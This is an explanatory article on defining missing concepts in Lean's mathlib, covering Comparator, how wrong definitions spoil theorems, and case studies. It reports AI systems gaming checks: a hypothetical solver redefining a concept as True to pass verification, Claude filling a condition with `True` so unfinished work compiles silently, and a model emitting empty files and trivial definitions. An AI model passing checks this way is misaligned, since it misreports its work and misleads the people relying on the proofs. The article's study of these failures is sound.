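# Writing new formal definitions when a mathematical library lacks the concept

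## Formal libraries and the concepts they lack

Formalization means writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. People do it with a proof assistant, a program that reads definitions, statements and proofs and rejects any proof with a gap. Many AI systems that do mathematics write in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Lean users share one large library, mathlib, which already has formal definitions of groups, measures, manifolds and thousands of other concepts.

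When a question uses a concept that the library lacks, somebody has to define it first. The computer can't check whether the new definition matches what the person asking had in mind.

### From a question to a checked proof

Usually, a person first asks a question in words. A translator, either a human or a model, then writes it as a formal statement in Lean, along with any new definitions the statement needs. A solver, now usually an AI system, searches for a proof. Finally, the proof is checked by Lean's kernel, a deliberately small program that implements Lean's logic and as little else as possible.

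Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a model built by the company Axiom Math. Researchers at the company give the model a problem in ordinary language, and it both translates the problem and proves it. A separate checker then verifies each step. Five journals had accepted papers built on such proofs by May 2026.

Formal proofs are attractive because nobody has to read them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Somebody still has to read the statement being proved. For the Riemann hypothesis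 that is easy, because mathlib already defines the zeta function. If it didn't, the translator would have had to define zeta, and an error in that definition could have meant that the 17 million lines proved something about a different function.

A statement definition is one that the final statement depends on, directly or through other definitions, so somebody has to trust it. A proof-only definition is used only inside the proof, so it cannot change the meaning of the theorem, however strange it is.

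### What the code looks like

A small example from graph theory covers most of the Lean a reader needs. In a tournament, every pair of players meets once and one of them wins.

```lean
structure Tournament (V : Type) where
  beats : V → V → Prop
  asymm : ∀ a b, beats a b → ¬ beats b a
  total : ∀ a b, a ≠ b → beats a b ∨ beats b a
```

A `structure` bundles data with conditions on the data. `V` is the type (roughly, the set) of players, and `beats` is a relation between them. The condition `asymm` rules out two players beating each other, and `total` requires that of any two different players one beats the other. A `def` gives a name to something:

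```lean
def Tournament.IsKing {V : Type} (T : Tournament V) (a : V) : Prop :=
  ∀ b, b ≠ a → T.beats a b ∨ ∃ c, T.beats a c ∧ T.beats c b
```

A king, then, is a player who beats every other player either directly or through one intermediary. A theorem has a statement, which comes before the `:=`, and a proof, which comes after it:

```lean
theorem Tournament.not_self {V : Type} (T : Tournament V) (a : V) :
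    ¬ T.beats a a :=
  fun h => T.asymm a a h h

theorem exists_king {V : Type} [Finite V] [Nonempty V] (T : Tournament V) :
    ∃ a, T.IsKing a := by
  sorry
```

The first proof is complete. If a player beats themselves (`h`), then `asymm` implies that they don't, which is a contradiction. The second theorem is true, but the keyword `sorry` stands in for its missing proof. Lean still compiles the file, but it prints a warning and records that the theorem depends on `sorry`. A translator typically gives a solver finished definitions and a finished statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The body of a definition can also be `sorry`, and the name then refers to an object of the right type about which nothing else is known.

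An `axiom` asserts something with no proof at all.

```lean
axiom king_unique {V : Type} (T : Tournament V) (a b : V) :
    T.IsKing a → T.IsKing b → a = b
```

This axiom might look plausible, but it is false. In rock-paper-scissors, all three players are kings. Anyone who adds the axiom can therefore prove that rock equals paper, and from that contradiction can prove any statement Lean can express.

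### Why a definition adds no contradictions

A definition can't do that kind of damage, because it only names something that Lean could already express. Take any proof that mentions `IsKing` and replace the name with its body throughout. What comes out is a proof that never mentions `IsKing`. If the file with the definition contained a proof of a contradiction, the file without it would contain one too. (Structures need slightly more care, since a `structure` creates a new type and is not a mere abbreviation. Lean's logic has rules for which new types a file may declare, and the kernel checks each declaration against them.)

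This argument does not guarantee that the definition is right. Without `b ≠ a →`, `IsKing` would also require a king to beat themselves or beat someone who beats them back, which no player in a tournament can do. Lean would still compile the definition and remain consistent, but `exists_king` would be false, and any theorem that begins "every king..." would be vacuously true because there would be no kings.

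The guarantee assumes that the kernel applies its own rules correctly, but in July 2026 its check on type declarations was found to have a bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes the fix for this bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered and which let a malicious program get a proof of any statement past the kernel. Kumar had published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help, that exploited it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as excerpted by skybrian, Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, and ordinary source code could not trigger the bug because Lean's frontend catches the bad declaration before it reaches the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) lists three further routes to a contradiction, all found by OpenAI's internal models and all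 dependent on deliberately constructed input. These bugs are good reasons to run a second, independent checker on proofs from strangers, but for a translator who writes an ordinary definition in good faith, omitting a condition such as `b ≠ a` is a much greater risk.

### How much is missing

Mathlib is very large by raw count. Its statistics page listed 124,201 definitions in February 2026, and an undated, probably older copy of the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems. What these numbers measure isn't obvious. When one contributor asked whether the total included auxiliary definitions that Lean generates automatically, the person who had quoted it didn't know.

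Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had claimed several times that about 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the results that now appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field. In *O(1000) definitions for Annals* (Commelin, Kudryashov and Buzzard, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Johan Commelin said he would have guessed at least ten times as many. He pointed out that if 1,000 were right, mathlib would be 99% finished, whereas it felt more like 10% or less.

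Buzzard replied that the number came from counting. The team had gone through about 250 recent *Annals* papers and written down every definition that mathlib lacked. They had hoped to find a few recurring concepts that would be obvious targets, but no concept came up as many as 20 times. Instead, they found many that each came up a few times, such as abelian varieties, Chern classes, knots, Shimura varieties, the Ising model and Ricci curvature. Roughly 100 entries would supply the missing definitions for most of the decade's papers. Adding another 100 for a journal with a different focus, and two supporting definitions for each entry, brings the total to 600, or 1,000 if rounded up generously.

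The weak step is the assumption that two supporting definitions are enough. Thomas Browning, who Buzzard said was helping to compile the list, thought two was too few. Robin Carlier estimated that one entry, the K-theory of stable infinity-categories, was a hundred or more non-trivial definitions away from mathlib. Michael Rothgang, a symplectic geometer, expected "symplectic geometry" alone to expand into dozens, perhaps hundreds. Bryan Wang observed that many entries were really whole theories.

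Buzzard then retreated to "under 1000 key definitions", granting that a key definition may need several others first. That is a reasonable estimate of how many key concepts a library would have to add to cover current research. The first hundred are based on a survey of papers, although the multipliers after that are guesses. It is much too low as an estimate of how many definitions somebody will have to write, because a translator who meets one missing concept should expect it to depend on others that are also missing.

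Later in the thread, Joseph Myers objected to using the journal as the measure, because combinatorialists publish less in generalist journals and the list had nothing on graph theory. Myers estimated that modern mathematics as a whole would need 10,000 definitions, and possibly far more, reasoning that covering it would take well over 100 graduate textbooks, each with well over 100 definitions found in none of the others.

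### The Annals Challenge

The survey was part of a larger project. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes a grant to Buzzard for a public dataset of hundreds of recent theorems from top journals, stated in Lean. In August 2026, *The Annals Challenge*, a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, announced the first result, 50 statements of theorems published in the *Annals* in the 2020s. Buzzard estimated that this covered around 20 percent of the journal's papers since 2020. An October paper on the project, *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), counts 157 papers still to do, which would put the share nearer a quarter if the dataset had not grown between August and October. Fifty statements is well short of the planned hundreds, even though the team of postdocs worked on little else.

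Getting even that far took many new definitions, a good number of which the team got through mathlib's review and into the library. Kazhdan's property (T), a rigidity condition on groups, was on Buzzard's list of missing concepts in February. By November an *Annals* theorem that uses it was sitting on a public leaderboard, and its statement fits on one line:

```lean
theorem theorem_1 (n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 6) : PropertyT (MulAut (FreeGroup (Fin n)))
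```

Everything hard about reading that line is inside `PropertyT`.

The team did not write full definitions for some concepts. A 2021 theorem of Dimitrov, Gao and Habegger bounds the number of rational points on a curve in terms of its genus and its Jacobian, a group attached to the curve. lean-eval's *Uniformity in Mordell–Lang for curves* leaves the definitions of the genus and the Jacobian as holes, in the style of `def genus ... : ℕ := sorry`, and lists properties that the definitions must satisfy. The solver has to supply the definitions as well as the proof.

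Solvers have started to do so. A November 2026 copy of lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* lists 264 problems solved by Axiom Math's prover. They include *Annals* theorems on Wilkie's conjecture, on rectangles inscribed in smooth curves and on multiplying integers in time proportional to *n* log *n*, as well as the property (T) theorem above. The list also includes the challenge of constructing the genus and the Jacobian themselves. But the benchmark accepts only problems that can mostly be stated with what mathlib already has, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup".

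The other 157 papers are different. The October paper lists symplectic geometry, Riemannian geometry, infinity categories, automorphic representations and Shimura varieties among the areas whose theorems are "often essentially impossible to even state right now". The team also had unexpected trouble with conventions that authors leave unstated. A paper may call something a solution of a differential equation without specifying whether it means a classical solution or one of several weaker notions, or it may mention a Fourier transform without saying whether it is a function or a distribution. An expert in the area knows which is meant, but the paper's definitions don't always make it clear to a translator, who has to choose.

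### Why Erdős problems were easy to state and Langlands is not

How hard a theorem is to prove has little to do with how hard it is to state. Here is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, that 4/*n* is always a sum of three unit fractions:

```lean
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

Some problems can be stated formally without any new definitions. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them about whole numbers, primes, graphs and sets of points, which mathlib has had for years. His problems are a main source for the collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), which contains 2,615 problem statements in Lean, 1,029 of them open research conjectures. Number theory and combinatorics make up more than half of the collection, but it still includes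 88 files of auxiliary definitions and lemmas that mathlib lacked.

Some *Annals* theorems are just as accessible. The counterexample in lean-eval's *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false* reduces to the claim that one particular packing has no perfect square among its curvatures, so a translator has to define little more than the set of curvatures.

Mathlib also has many gaps in combinatorics. Contributors to the February thread noted that it still lacked cuts, flows and edge colourings of graphs. But each of these builds directly on the definition of a graph, so a careful translator can write one in a few lines and a reader can check it in a few minutes. The work needed to define and check a concept grows with its dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of prior concepts that it rests on.

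The Langlands programme, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with the representation theory of groups, is among the deepest areas of mathematics. Commelin and colleagues relay Buzzard's account of one phrase from a recent *Annals* theorem, "cuspidal automorphic representation". Its definition depends on automorphic representations, automorphic forms, reductive groups, unipotent subgroups and unipotent elements, each defined using the next. All of these were missing in February 2026, and they form only one path through what Buzzard called "a finite directed graph of missing definitions". A mistake in any of them carries through to the definition of a cuspidal automorphic representation.

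Some of the links are theorems rather than definitions. One step turns a smooth real algebraic variety into a smooth manifold, and to show that the result is a manifold, someone must first prove theorems such as the implicit function theorem in a suitable form. Rothgang had a prototype of a closely related construction, but completing it depended on two master's theses.

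## How a wrong definition passes the checker and spoils the theorems

A mistaken definition can ruin a theorem if the theorem's statement depends on it, even through a long chain of other definitions. If only the proof uses the definition, the mistake doesn't change what the theorem means.

### The definitions behind Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. They also had to define many concepts that mathlib lacked. None of those concepts appears in the statement, which in Lean looks like this:

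```lean
theorem flt (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ¬ ∃ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n
```

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and order. Mathlib already had a formal statement of it, without a proof. The one-line goal was the only Lean that humans wrote during the run, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

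All the definitions the agents wrote are therefore proof-only. If they had defined something badly, a later step might have failed and left them without a proof. If every step had gone through anyway, the theorem they proved would still be Fermat's.

Some of their definitions differ from the textbook. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean code with the papers it follows. One of the concepts is "modular", a property of elliptic curves (curves given by certain cubic equations) that is central to Andrew Wiles's original proof. In the main source for the Lean proof, a curve is modular if, among other equivalent conditions, there is a non-constant map to it from a particular standard curve. The Lean definition requires a modular form (a very symmetric function of a complex variable) whose coefficients match numbers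 obtained by counting the curve's points modulo primes. Asher found no theorem in the code connecting the two descriptions.

This doesn't matter for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would matter to somebody who cited the intermediate result "these curves are modular" by itself, because `IsModular` would then be a statement definition. Which definitions a reader has to trust depends on which theorem the reader cares about.

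Vacuous lemmas are also harmless inside a proof. They can't be used to derive anything false, because anyone who applies a lemma must first prove its hypotheses. On the seventh day of the run, one agent noticed that the hypotheses of a lemma about Galois representations might be impossible to satisfy for most values of one exponent, which would make the lemma true but useless for those values.

Most research theorems need at least some new definitions in their statements. Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, describe a Lean proof of Carleson's theorem that the Fourier series of a continuous periodic function converges to the function at almost every point. Stating the theorem took one new definition, the partial Fourier sum. They deduced it from their main result, a generalization to a large class of metric spaces. Stating that result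 requires defining those spaces, a family of functions that satisfies five conditions, a kernel that satisfies two inequalities, and an operator built from all of these. The team put everything that the main statements depend on into a single file of 170 lines, out of about 35,600 in the whole project. A reader who trusts mathlib and Lean's kernel can learn what the team proved from that file alone.

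A theorem's assumptions are also part of its statement. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) comes with a partial Lean formalization that takes up to 17 results from the literature as explicit hypotheses. This saves a great deal of proving, but it makes the statement depend on the definition of every new concept in those hypotheses. If a wrong definition made even one hypothesis false, the theorem would be vacuous.

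### Comparator

A solver who can change the statement definitions has an easy way to cheat. Suppose a translator asks for a proof that every finite tournament has a king, as in the example above, and the solver sends back a file with this definition:

```lean
def Tournament.IsKing {V : Type} (T : Tournament V) (a : V) : Prop := True
```

Now every player is a king. The theorem `exists_king` looks exactly as the translator wrote it. Its proof takes one line and uses no unusual axioms, and the kernel accepts it.

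Comparator is a tool that prevents this. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, launched it in June 2026, according to Lean FRO's *About*. It takes two files. The challenge file comes from the translator and holds the definitions and the statement, with `sorry` for the proof. The solution file comes from the solver and holds the same statement with a real proof. As Lean's *Comparator* documents, the tool builds both files in a sandbox, so that malicious code can't tamper with the check, and exports the results. It then does the following:

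1. It compares every declaration that the statement uses, including those it uses only through other definitions, and rejects the solution if any of them differs. The fake `IsKing` fails here.
2. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. This excludes `sorry` and home-made axioms such as `king_unique`.
3. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through a second kernel, nanoda.

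The solver can still add definitions that only the proof uses, and the Fermat agents wrote thousands of lines of them. Buzzard, who has a grant to formalize a different proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's code and ran Comparator on it. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the code passed, although compiling it on a machine with 96 cores took nearly 20 times as long as compiling mathlib. Anthropic used the same kind of check to confirm that its agents had proved mathlib's version of the statement.

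All this protects the translator's definitions from the solver, but not from the translator's own mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls Comparator the gold standard, but lists human error in the challenge file among the risks that remain. If the translator had written `IsKing := True`, even an honest solver would have had to use that definition to pass Comparator.

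The guarantee is also weaker where the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, as the Annals Challenge did with the genus and the Jacobian of a curve. Comparator then checks only that the new definition has the right name and type, passes the kernel and uses permitted axioms. In an example from Lean's documentation, the solver has to find a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence trivially. The documentation therefore requires a further check, perhaps by a person, whenever a solver supplies a definition.

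### Which errors make a theorem too weak

Let D be the concept that the person asking had in mind, and D′ the definition that the translator wrote. D′ is too narrow if it leaves out some things that are D. It is too broad if it lets in some things that aren't. (A bad definition can do both.) The effect on a theorem depends on how the theorem uses the concept:

| Form of the theorem | D′ is too narrow | D′ is too broad |
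|---|---|---|
| Every D′ has property Q | Too weak, and empty if nothing is D′ | Too strong, possibly false |
| Some D′ has property Q | Too strong, possibly false | Too weak |
| No D′ has property Q | Too weak, and empty if nothing is D′ | Too strong, possibly false |
| Not every D′ has property Q | Too strong, possibly false | Too weak |

The last row follows from the second because "Not every D′ has Q" means that some D′ lacks Q, which is a claim of existence. Putting "not" in front of any statement swaps the two columns.

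A statement that is too weak is more obviously dangerous than one that is too strong, because a solver can prove it and people will believe that the question is settled. Proving a statement that is too strong does no harm, since the intended theorem follows from it. But usually the solver can't prove it, and many solvers also try to disprove conjectures. A solver that refutes "every D′ has Q" may have found a D′ that lacks Q but isn't a D. The kernel will certify this refutation even though it doesn't refute the intended conjecture.

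*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, uses the term "over-constrained" for a formal statement that is weaker than the mathematician's claim. A definition of D that is too narrow has this effect in a theorem about every D, but it makes a theorem that some D exists stronger than the claim.

A translator therefore can't avoid errors by always choosing the narrower definition, or always the broader one. A narrow definition that is harmless in one theorem might later be used in a theorem of the opposite form. Many theorems also use a concept twice. In "every D is contained in a larger D", a narrow D′ leaves fewer cases to prove but makes each of them harder, so the formal statement may neither imply the intended one nor follow from it.

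### A Sidon set with one element

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, ignoring the order of the two numbers. The set {1, 2, 5, 7} is one because its ten sums are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. The set {1, 2, 3} isn't, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2.

Here is a plausible way to write this in Lean:

```lean
def IsSidon (A : Set ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a ∈ A, ∀ b ∈ A, ∀ c ∈ A, ∀ d ∈ A,
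    a + b = c + d → a = c ∧ b = d
```

It reads well. If two sums agree, then the numbers that went into them agree. But the translator has forgotten "apart from the order". Take any two members x and y of A. Since x + y = y + x, the definition applies with a = x, b = y, c = y and d = x, and gives x = y. So A has at most one element. Lean accepts the argument in one line:

```lean
theorem at_most_one {A : Set ℕ} (h : IsSidon A) :
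    ∀ x ∈ A, ∀ y ∈ A, x = y :=
  fun x hx y hy => (h x hx y hy y hy x hx (Nat.add_comm x y)).1
```

A correct definition would end in `(a = c ∧ b = d) ∨ (a = d ∧ b = c)`.

The basic theorem about Sidon sets is that they can't be large. If a Sidon set has m elements, all between 1 and N, then its m(m + 1)/2 pairwise sums are all different and lie between 2 and 2N. So m(m + 1)/2 is at most 2N − 1, and m is less than 2√N. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán improved this bound in 1941 to √N plus a much smaller term, and Erdős later asked how small the extra term can be. With the wrong definition, m is at most 1, and these upper bounds become trivial. A solver could easily prove a stronger bound than Erdős and Turán's, and Comparator would accept the proof.

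The same mistake that makes upper bounds trivial makes lower bounds false. For example, {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set with four elements between 1 and 7, but under the wrong definition no such set exists. Someone who tried to formalize both kinds of bound would notice the mistake quickly, but someone who needed only the upper bound might not.

The translator can also easily make the definition too broad. Suppose they try to avoid the problem with order by requiring a, b, c and d to be four different numbers. Then {1, 2, 3} counts as a Sidon set, since it doesn't have four different members to test. (Mathematicians study this weaker condition under the name "weak Sidon set".) The false claim that {1, 2, 3} contains a three-element Sidon set can then be proved.

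Both mistakes are easy to see in a three-line definition, but they are likely to be harder to see in a concept that depends on a dozen others.

### The reductive-group experiment

In February 2026 Buzzard asked on the Lean community's chat server how best to get an AI to formalize "connected reductive group over a field". The thread, *AI Lean definitions* (Asher, 2026), records two attempts with Claude. Buzzard wanted the definition because the Langlands programme is mostly about automorphic representations of such groups, and he thought mathlib still needed many thousands of lines before it could define those representations.

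An affine algebraic group is, roughly, a group described by polynomial equations, with a multiplication that is also polynomial. The standard example is GLₙ, the invertible n × n matrices. Strictly speaking, an algebraic group is not itself a group, as Buzzard warned at the start. Its equations have solutions over many different number systems, and for each system the solutions, called points, form an ordinary group.

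A matrix g is unipotent if some power of g − 1 is zero. For example, let

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g - 1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (g-1)^2 = 0.$$

The unipotent radical of an algebraic group is its largest smooth, connected, normal subgroup made up of unipotent elements. "Normal" means that conjugating the subgroup by any element of the group gives the same subgroup, "connected" that it is in one piece, and "smooth" that it has no singular points. A group is reductive if this radical is trivial. GLₙ is reductive, but the group of invertible upper triangular 2 × 2 matrices is not, because its unipotent radical consists of the matrices with 1s on the diagonal, including the g above.

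Over some fields of characteristic p, where adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, definitions that look equivalent differ. Buzzard consulted Brian Conrad, an expert on these groups, who recommended taking the unipotent radical after enlarging the field to its algebraic closure, in which every polynomial equation in one variable has a solution.

Justin Asher, who would later audit the Fermat proof, had already asked Claude for a definition. Buzzard rejected Claude's answer because, as far as he could tell, it was wrong in characteristic p. Kim Morrison then gave Claude a set of Conrad's notes and Buzzard's explanation and asked for a preliminary definition, deliberately contributing no mathematics. Morrison told Claude that the result could be incomplete and that some things might have to be stubbed out.

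#### The first draft

Morrison saw that the first draft was wrong and had Claude get a second opinion from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex made five criticisms.

The most basic error concerned the points of the group. Claude had represented an algebraic group by its ring of functions A, a standard choice, together with a map Δ that encodes the group's multiplication. (A ring with this extra structure is a Hopf algebra.) A point then corresponds to a homomorphism from A to the field k, which takes each function to its value at that point. The draft instead defined a point as an element g of A with Δ(g) = g ⊗ g. These elements are functions on the group, not points of it. For GLₙ they are the powers of the determinant, which commute with each other, so Claude's "group of points" of GLₙ was commutative, although matrix multiplication isn't.

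This led to a second error, in the definition of "unipotent". The draft called g unipotent if some power of g − 1 is zero, the usual formula for matrices. But g was now an element of A, and the draft also assumed that A is reduced, meaning that no non-zero element of A has a power equal to zero. The argument is short:

$$(g-1)^m = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; g - 1 = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; g = 1.$$

The formula works for matrices because the square of a non-zero matrix can be zero. In a reduced ring, only g = 1 satisfies it. Every group in the draft therefore had exactly one unipotent element and a trivial unipotent radical, which made it reductive. This included the group of upper triangular matrices.

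This is what we would expect from the table above. "Reductive" means that there is no non-trivial unipotent subgroup of a certain kind, so a definition of "unipotent" that is too narrow makes the definition of "reductive" too broad, and in this case as broad as possible.

Codex also objected that the draft defined the unipotent radical as a subgroup of the group of points, when it should be an algebraic group. The points alone may not determine the algebraic group. In characteristic p, for example, the equation xᵖ = 1 defines a nontrivial algebraic group whose only point over a field is 1.

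The fourth criticism was that the draft's condition for "connected" was too strong because it required A to be an integral domain (a product of two non-zero elements is never zero). That is right for rings in general, but the two conditions are equivalent for smooth algebraic groups over a field, so this may not have been an error. The last criticism was that Claude had probably rebuilt something already in mathlib. Codex found the two mistakes that mattered most, but a reader would still have needed to know the subject to tell the real mistakes from the other criticisms.

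#### The revised draft

Claude revised the code after this exchange and had a new version up within an hour of the first. Buzzard went through it and found this:

```lean
class ReductiveGroup : Prop extends AffineAlgGroup k A where
```

A `class` is a kind of structure that Lean can find and fill in automatically, and `extends` means that it includes all the conditions of another structure. The conditions that make an affine algebraic group reductive should come after `where`, but there weren't any. Semisimple groups, which came a few lines later, satisfy a stricter condition than reductive groups: the radical, a subgroup that contains the unipotent radical and is usually larger, must be trivial.

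```lean
class SemisimpleGroup : Prop extends ReductiveGroup k A where
  radical_trivial : True
```

The field has the right name, but its condition is `True`, which always holds. In the revised draft, every affine algebraic group was therefore reductive, and every reductive group was semisimple. GLₙ, which is reductive but not semisimple, would have counted as both.

Buzzard said this "doesn't bode well". He had the impression he was reading 12,000 lines, though Morrison pointed out that only about 750 of them were Lean.

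The first draft accidentally made every group reductive because two assumptions interacted. The second had the same effect because Claude wrote `True` in place of the missing condition. The prompt had allowed stubs, but a `sorry` would have left a trace in every theorem built on it. `True` compiles without a warning, and a reader or another model would assume from the name `radical_trivial` that the work was done.

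Asher also had Claude try again using Buzzard's advice, but when Buzzard clicked the link to the result, nothing happened. Johan Commelin objected that this version involved a human expert, which Morrison had designed the experiment to avoid.

Claude's planning was better than its code. It had written a plan for future work along with the revision, and two days later Buzzard judged the plan coherent, apart from some suggestions to settle for special cases. He had at first doubted its definition of "smooth", which required only that the ring of functions stay reduced over the algebraic closure. Two crossing lines satisfy that condition, but the point where they cross is singular. Buzzard wondered whether the condition is enough for groups. It is, because a group that satisfies it always has a smooth point, and multiplication by group elements carries that point to every other point.

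He also suggested avoiding the definition of the unipotent radical by requiring only that, over the algebraic closure, the group has no non-trivial smooth connected unipotent normal subgroup. The discussion then turned to which theorems should be provable from a correct definition.

#### What has happened since

This was one concept, with the models of February 2026 and very little iteration. By September, Claude agents had written definitions for large parts of modern number theory and built the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on them. Anthropic quotes Buzzard as concluding that AI-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". Other projects aim to organise such work. One is Tau Ceti, a collection of AI-written Lean mathematics that builds on mathlib. According to Lean FRO's history, it launched in July with humans in charge of the roadmaps and AI systems as adversarial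 reviewers.

The agents in the Fermat project had two advantages over Claude in February. First, before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early. Second, the proof tested the definition of "modular", because the agents had to prove that a certain curve is modular and then use its modularity to reach a contradiction. A much too narrow definition would probably have made the first step impossible, and a much too broad one would probably have made the second impossible. No theorem in the February draft used `ReductiveGroup`, so nothing tested whether its definition was too narrow or too broad.

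The Fermat proof is good evidence that models can now write definitions that work for a purpose. It is weaker evidence about statement definitions. A solver takes these as given, and somebody may rely on them before they have had to support a difficult argument. For Langlands, the *Annals* team's October list of gaps still included automorphic representations.

### Kinds of failure

The same failures occur with other concepts. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a paper's theorems into Lean. The system at first accepted any file that compiled, and in the first run all five files were empty. Porto then required at least one real declaration, and the model wrote `def CongruentNumber := True`. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle with rational sides, but this definition doesn't mention a number. After a stricter prompt, the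 model wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. Later files had a `sorry` inside a definition, or gave only one direction of an "if and only if".

The failures that concern definitions fall into a few types:

| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | `True` or `sorry` stands where the content should be | `radical_trivial : True` |
| Empty | Nothing satisfies the definition | A king who must also beat themselves |
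| Universal | Everything of the right type satisfies it | "Reductive" in Claude's first draft |
| Too narrow | It leaves out genuine cases | Sidon sets with at most one element |
| Too broad | It lets in false cases | {1, 2, 3} as a Sidon set |
| Wrong kind of object | It describes something else altogether | Functions on a group in place of its points |
| Arbitrary values | It relies on a function outside the function's domain | "Mean zero" for a distribution with no mean |

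These types of error overlap. A placeholder `True` usually makes a definition universal, and Claude's definition of "unipotent", which used the wrong kind of object, was practically empty because only the identity satisfied it. Empty and universal definitions are the extreme cases of narrow and broad ones, and automatic checks are most likely to find them. Definitions that are wrong only for some objects are harder to detect, since they may be correct for all the familiar examples.

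In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of its type, so it returns an arbitrary value where a mathematician working on paper could leave the result undefined. In mathlib, dividing by zero gives 0, as does taking the square root of a negative real number or subtracting 5 from 2 in the natural numbers. This convention does not make the system inconsistent, and it is often convenient because theorems need fewer side conditions. But a definition can pick up these values without its author noticing.

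The Lean statement of the Erdős–Straus conjecture above includes the annotation `ℚ` so that the division is between rational numbers. Without it, Lean would divide natural numbers and round down. Then 4/n would be 0 for every n ≥ 5, and 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 would also be 0, so x = y = z = 2 would prove the conjecture for all those n. The few remaining cases are just as easy.

Integrals behave in the same way. This looks like a reasonable definition of a probability distribution with mean zero:

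```lean
def MeanZero (μ : Measure ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∫ x, x ∂μ = 0
```

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no mean because the integral that would define it doesn't converge. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to such integrals, so the Cauchy distribution satisfies `MeanZero`. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from a distribution with mean zero approaches zero. But the average of any number of Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so it doesn't approach zero, and this basic theorem of probability is false when stated with `MeanZero`. To repair the definition, the translator has to add the condition that the integral converges, which a textbook author would take for granted when writing the integral.

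## Finding what is missing and writing the prerequisites

Before writing any definitions, a translator has to find out which ones the library lacks. Köthe's conjecture, a 1930 problem in algebra, is a good example because it needs only one new definition.

Köthe's conjecture is about rings in which ab and ba may differ. A left ideal is a set of elements closed under addition and under multiplication on the left by any element of the ring. A right ideal is defined the same way with multiplication on the right, and a two-sided ideal is both a left and a right ideal. An ideal is nil if each of its elements has a power equal to zero. The conjecture is that if {0} is the only nil two-sided ideal of a ring, then it is also the only nil left or right ideal.

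The translator's work goes like this:

1. List the concepts in the statement. Here they are rings, nil ideals, and left, right and two-sided ideals.
2. Search the library for each one. Mathlib has rings and all three kinds of ideal, but not nil ideals.
3. Check that each match is the same concept and not just a similar name.
4. Break each missing concept into simpler ones and search for those. A nil ideal is an ideal whose elements are all nilpotent (have a power equal to zero), and mathlib has `IsNilpotent`. A deeper concept may take many rounds.
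5. Write the missing definitions, starting with those that depend only on the library.

### How Aria builds definitions

*ARIA* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automates all five steps. The system represents a statement as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each concept to the concepts needed to define it.

Aria builds the graph starting from the concept to be defined. A language model lists the concept's immediate prerequisites, such as "finitely generated ideal" and "prime ideal" for "finitely generated prime ideal". For each prerequisite, Aria queries LeanSearch, a search engine for mathlib, which returns a ranked list of definitions and theorems with descriptions in ordinary language. The model then selects the entry that defines the prerequisite, or returns `null` if there isn't one. After a `null`, the model lists the prerequisites of the missing concept, and Aria searches for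 those. The graph is finished when every branch ends in a mathlib entry.

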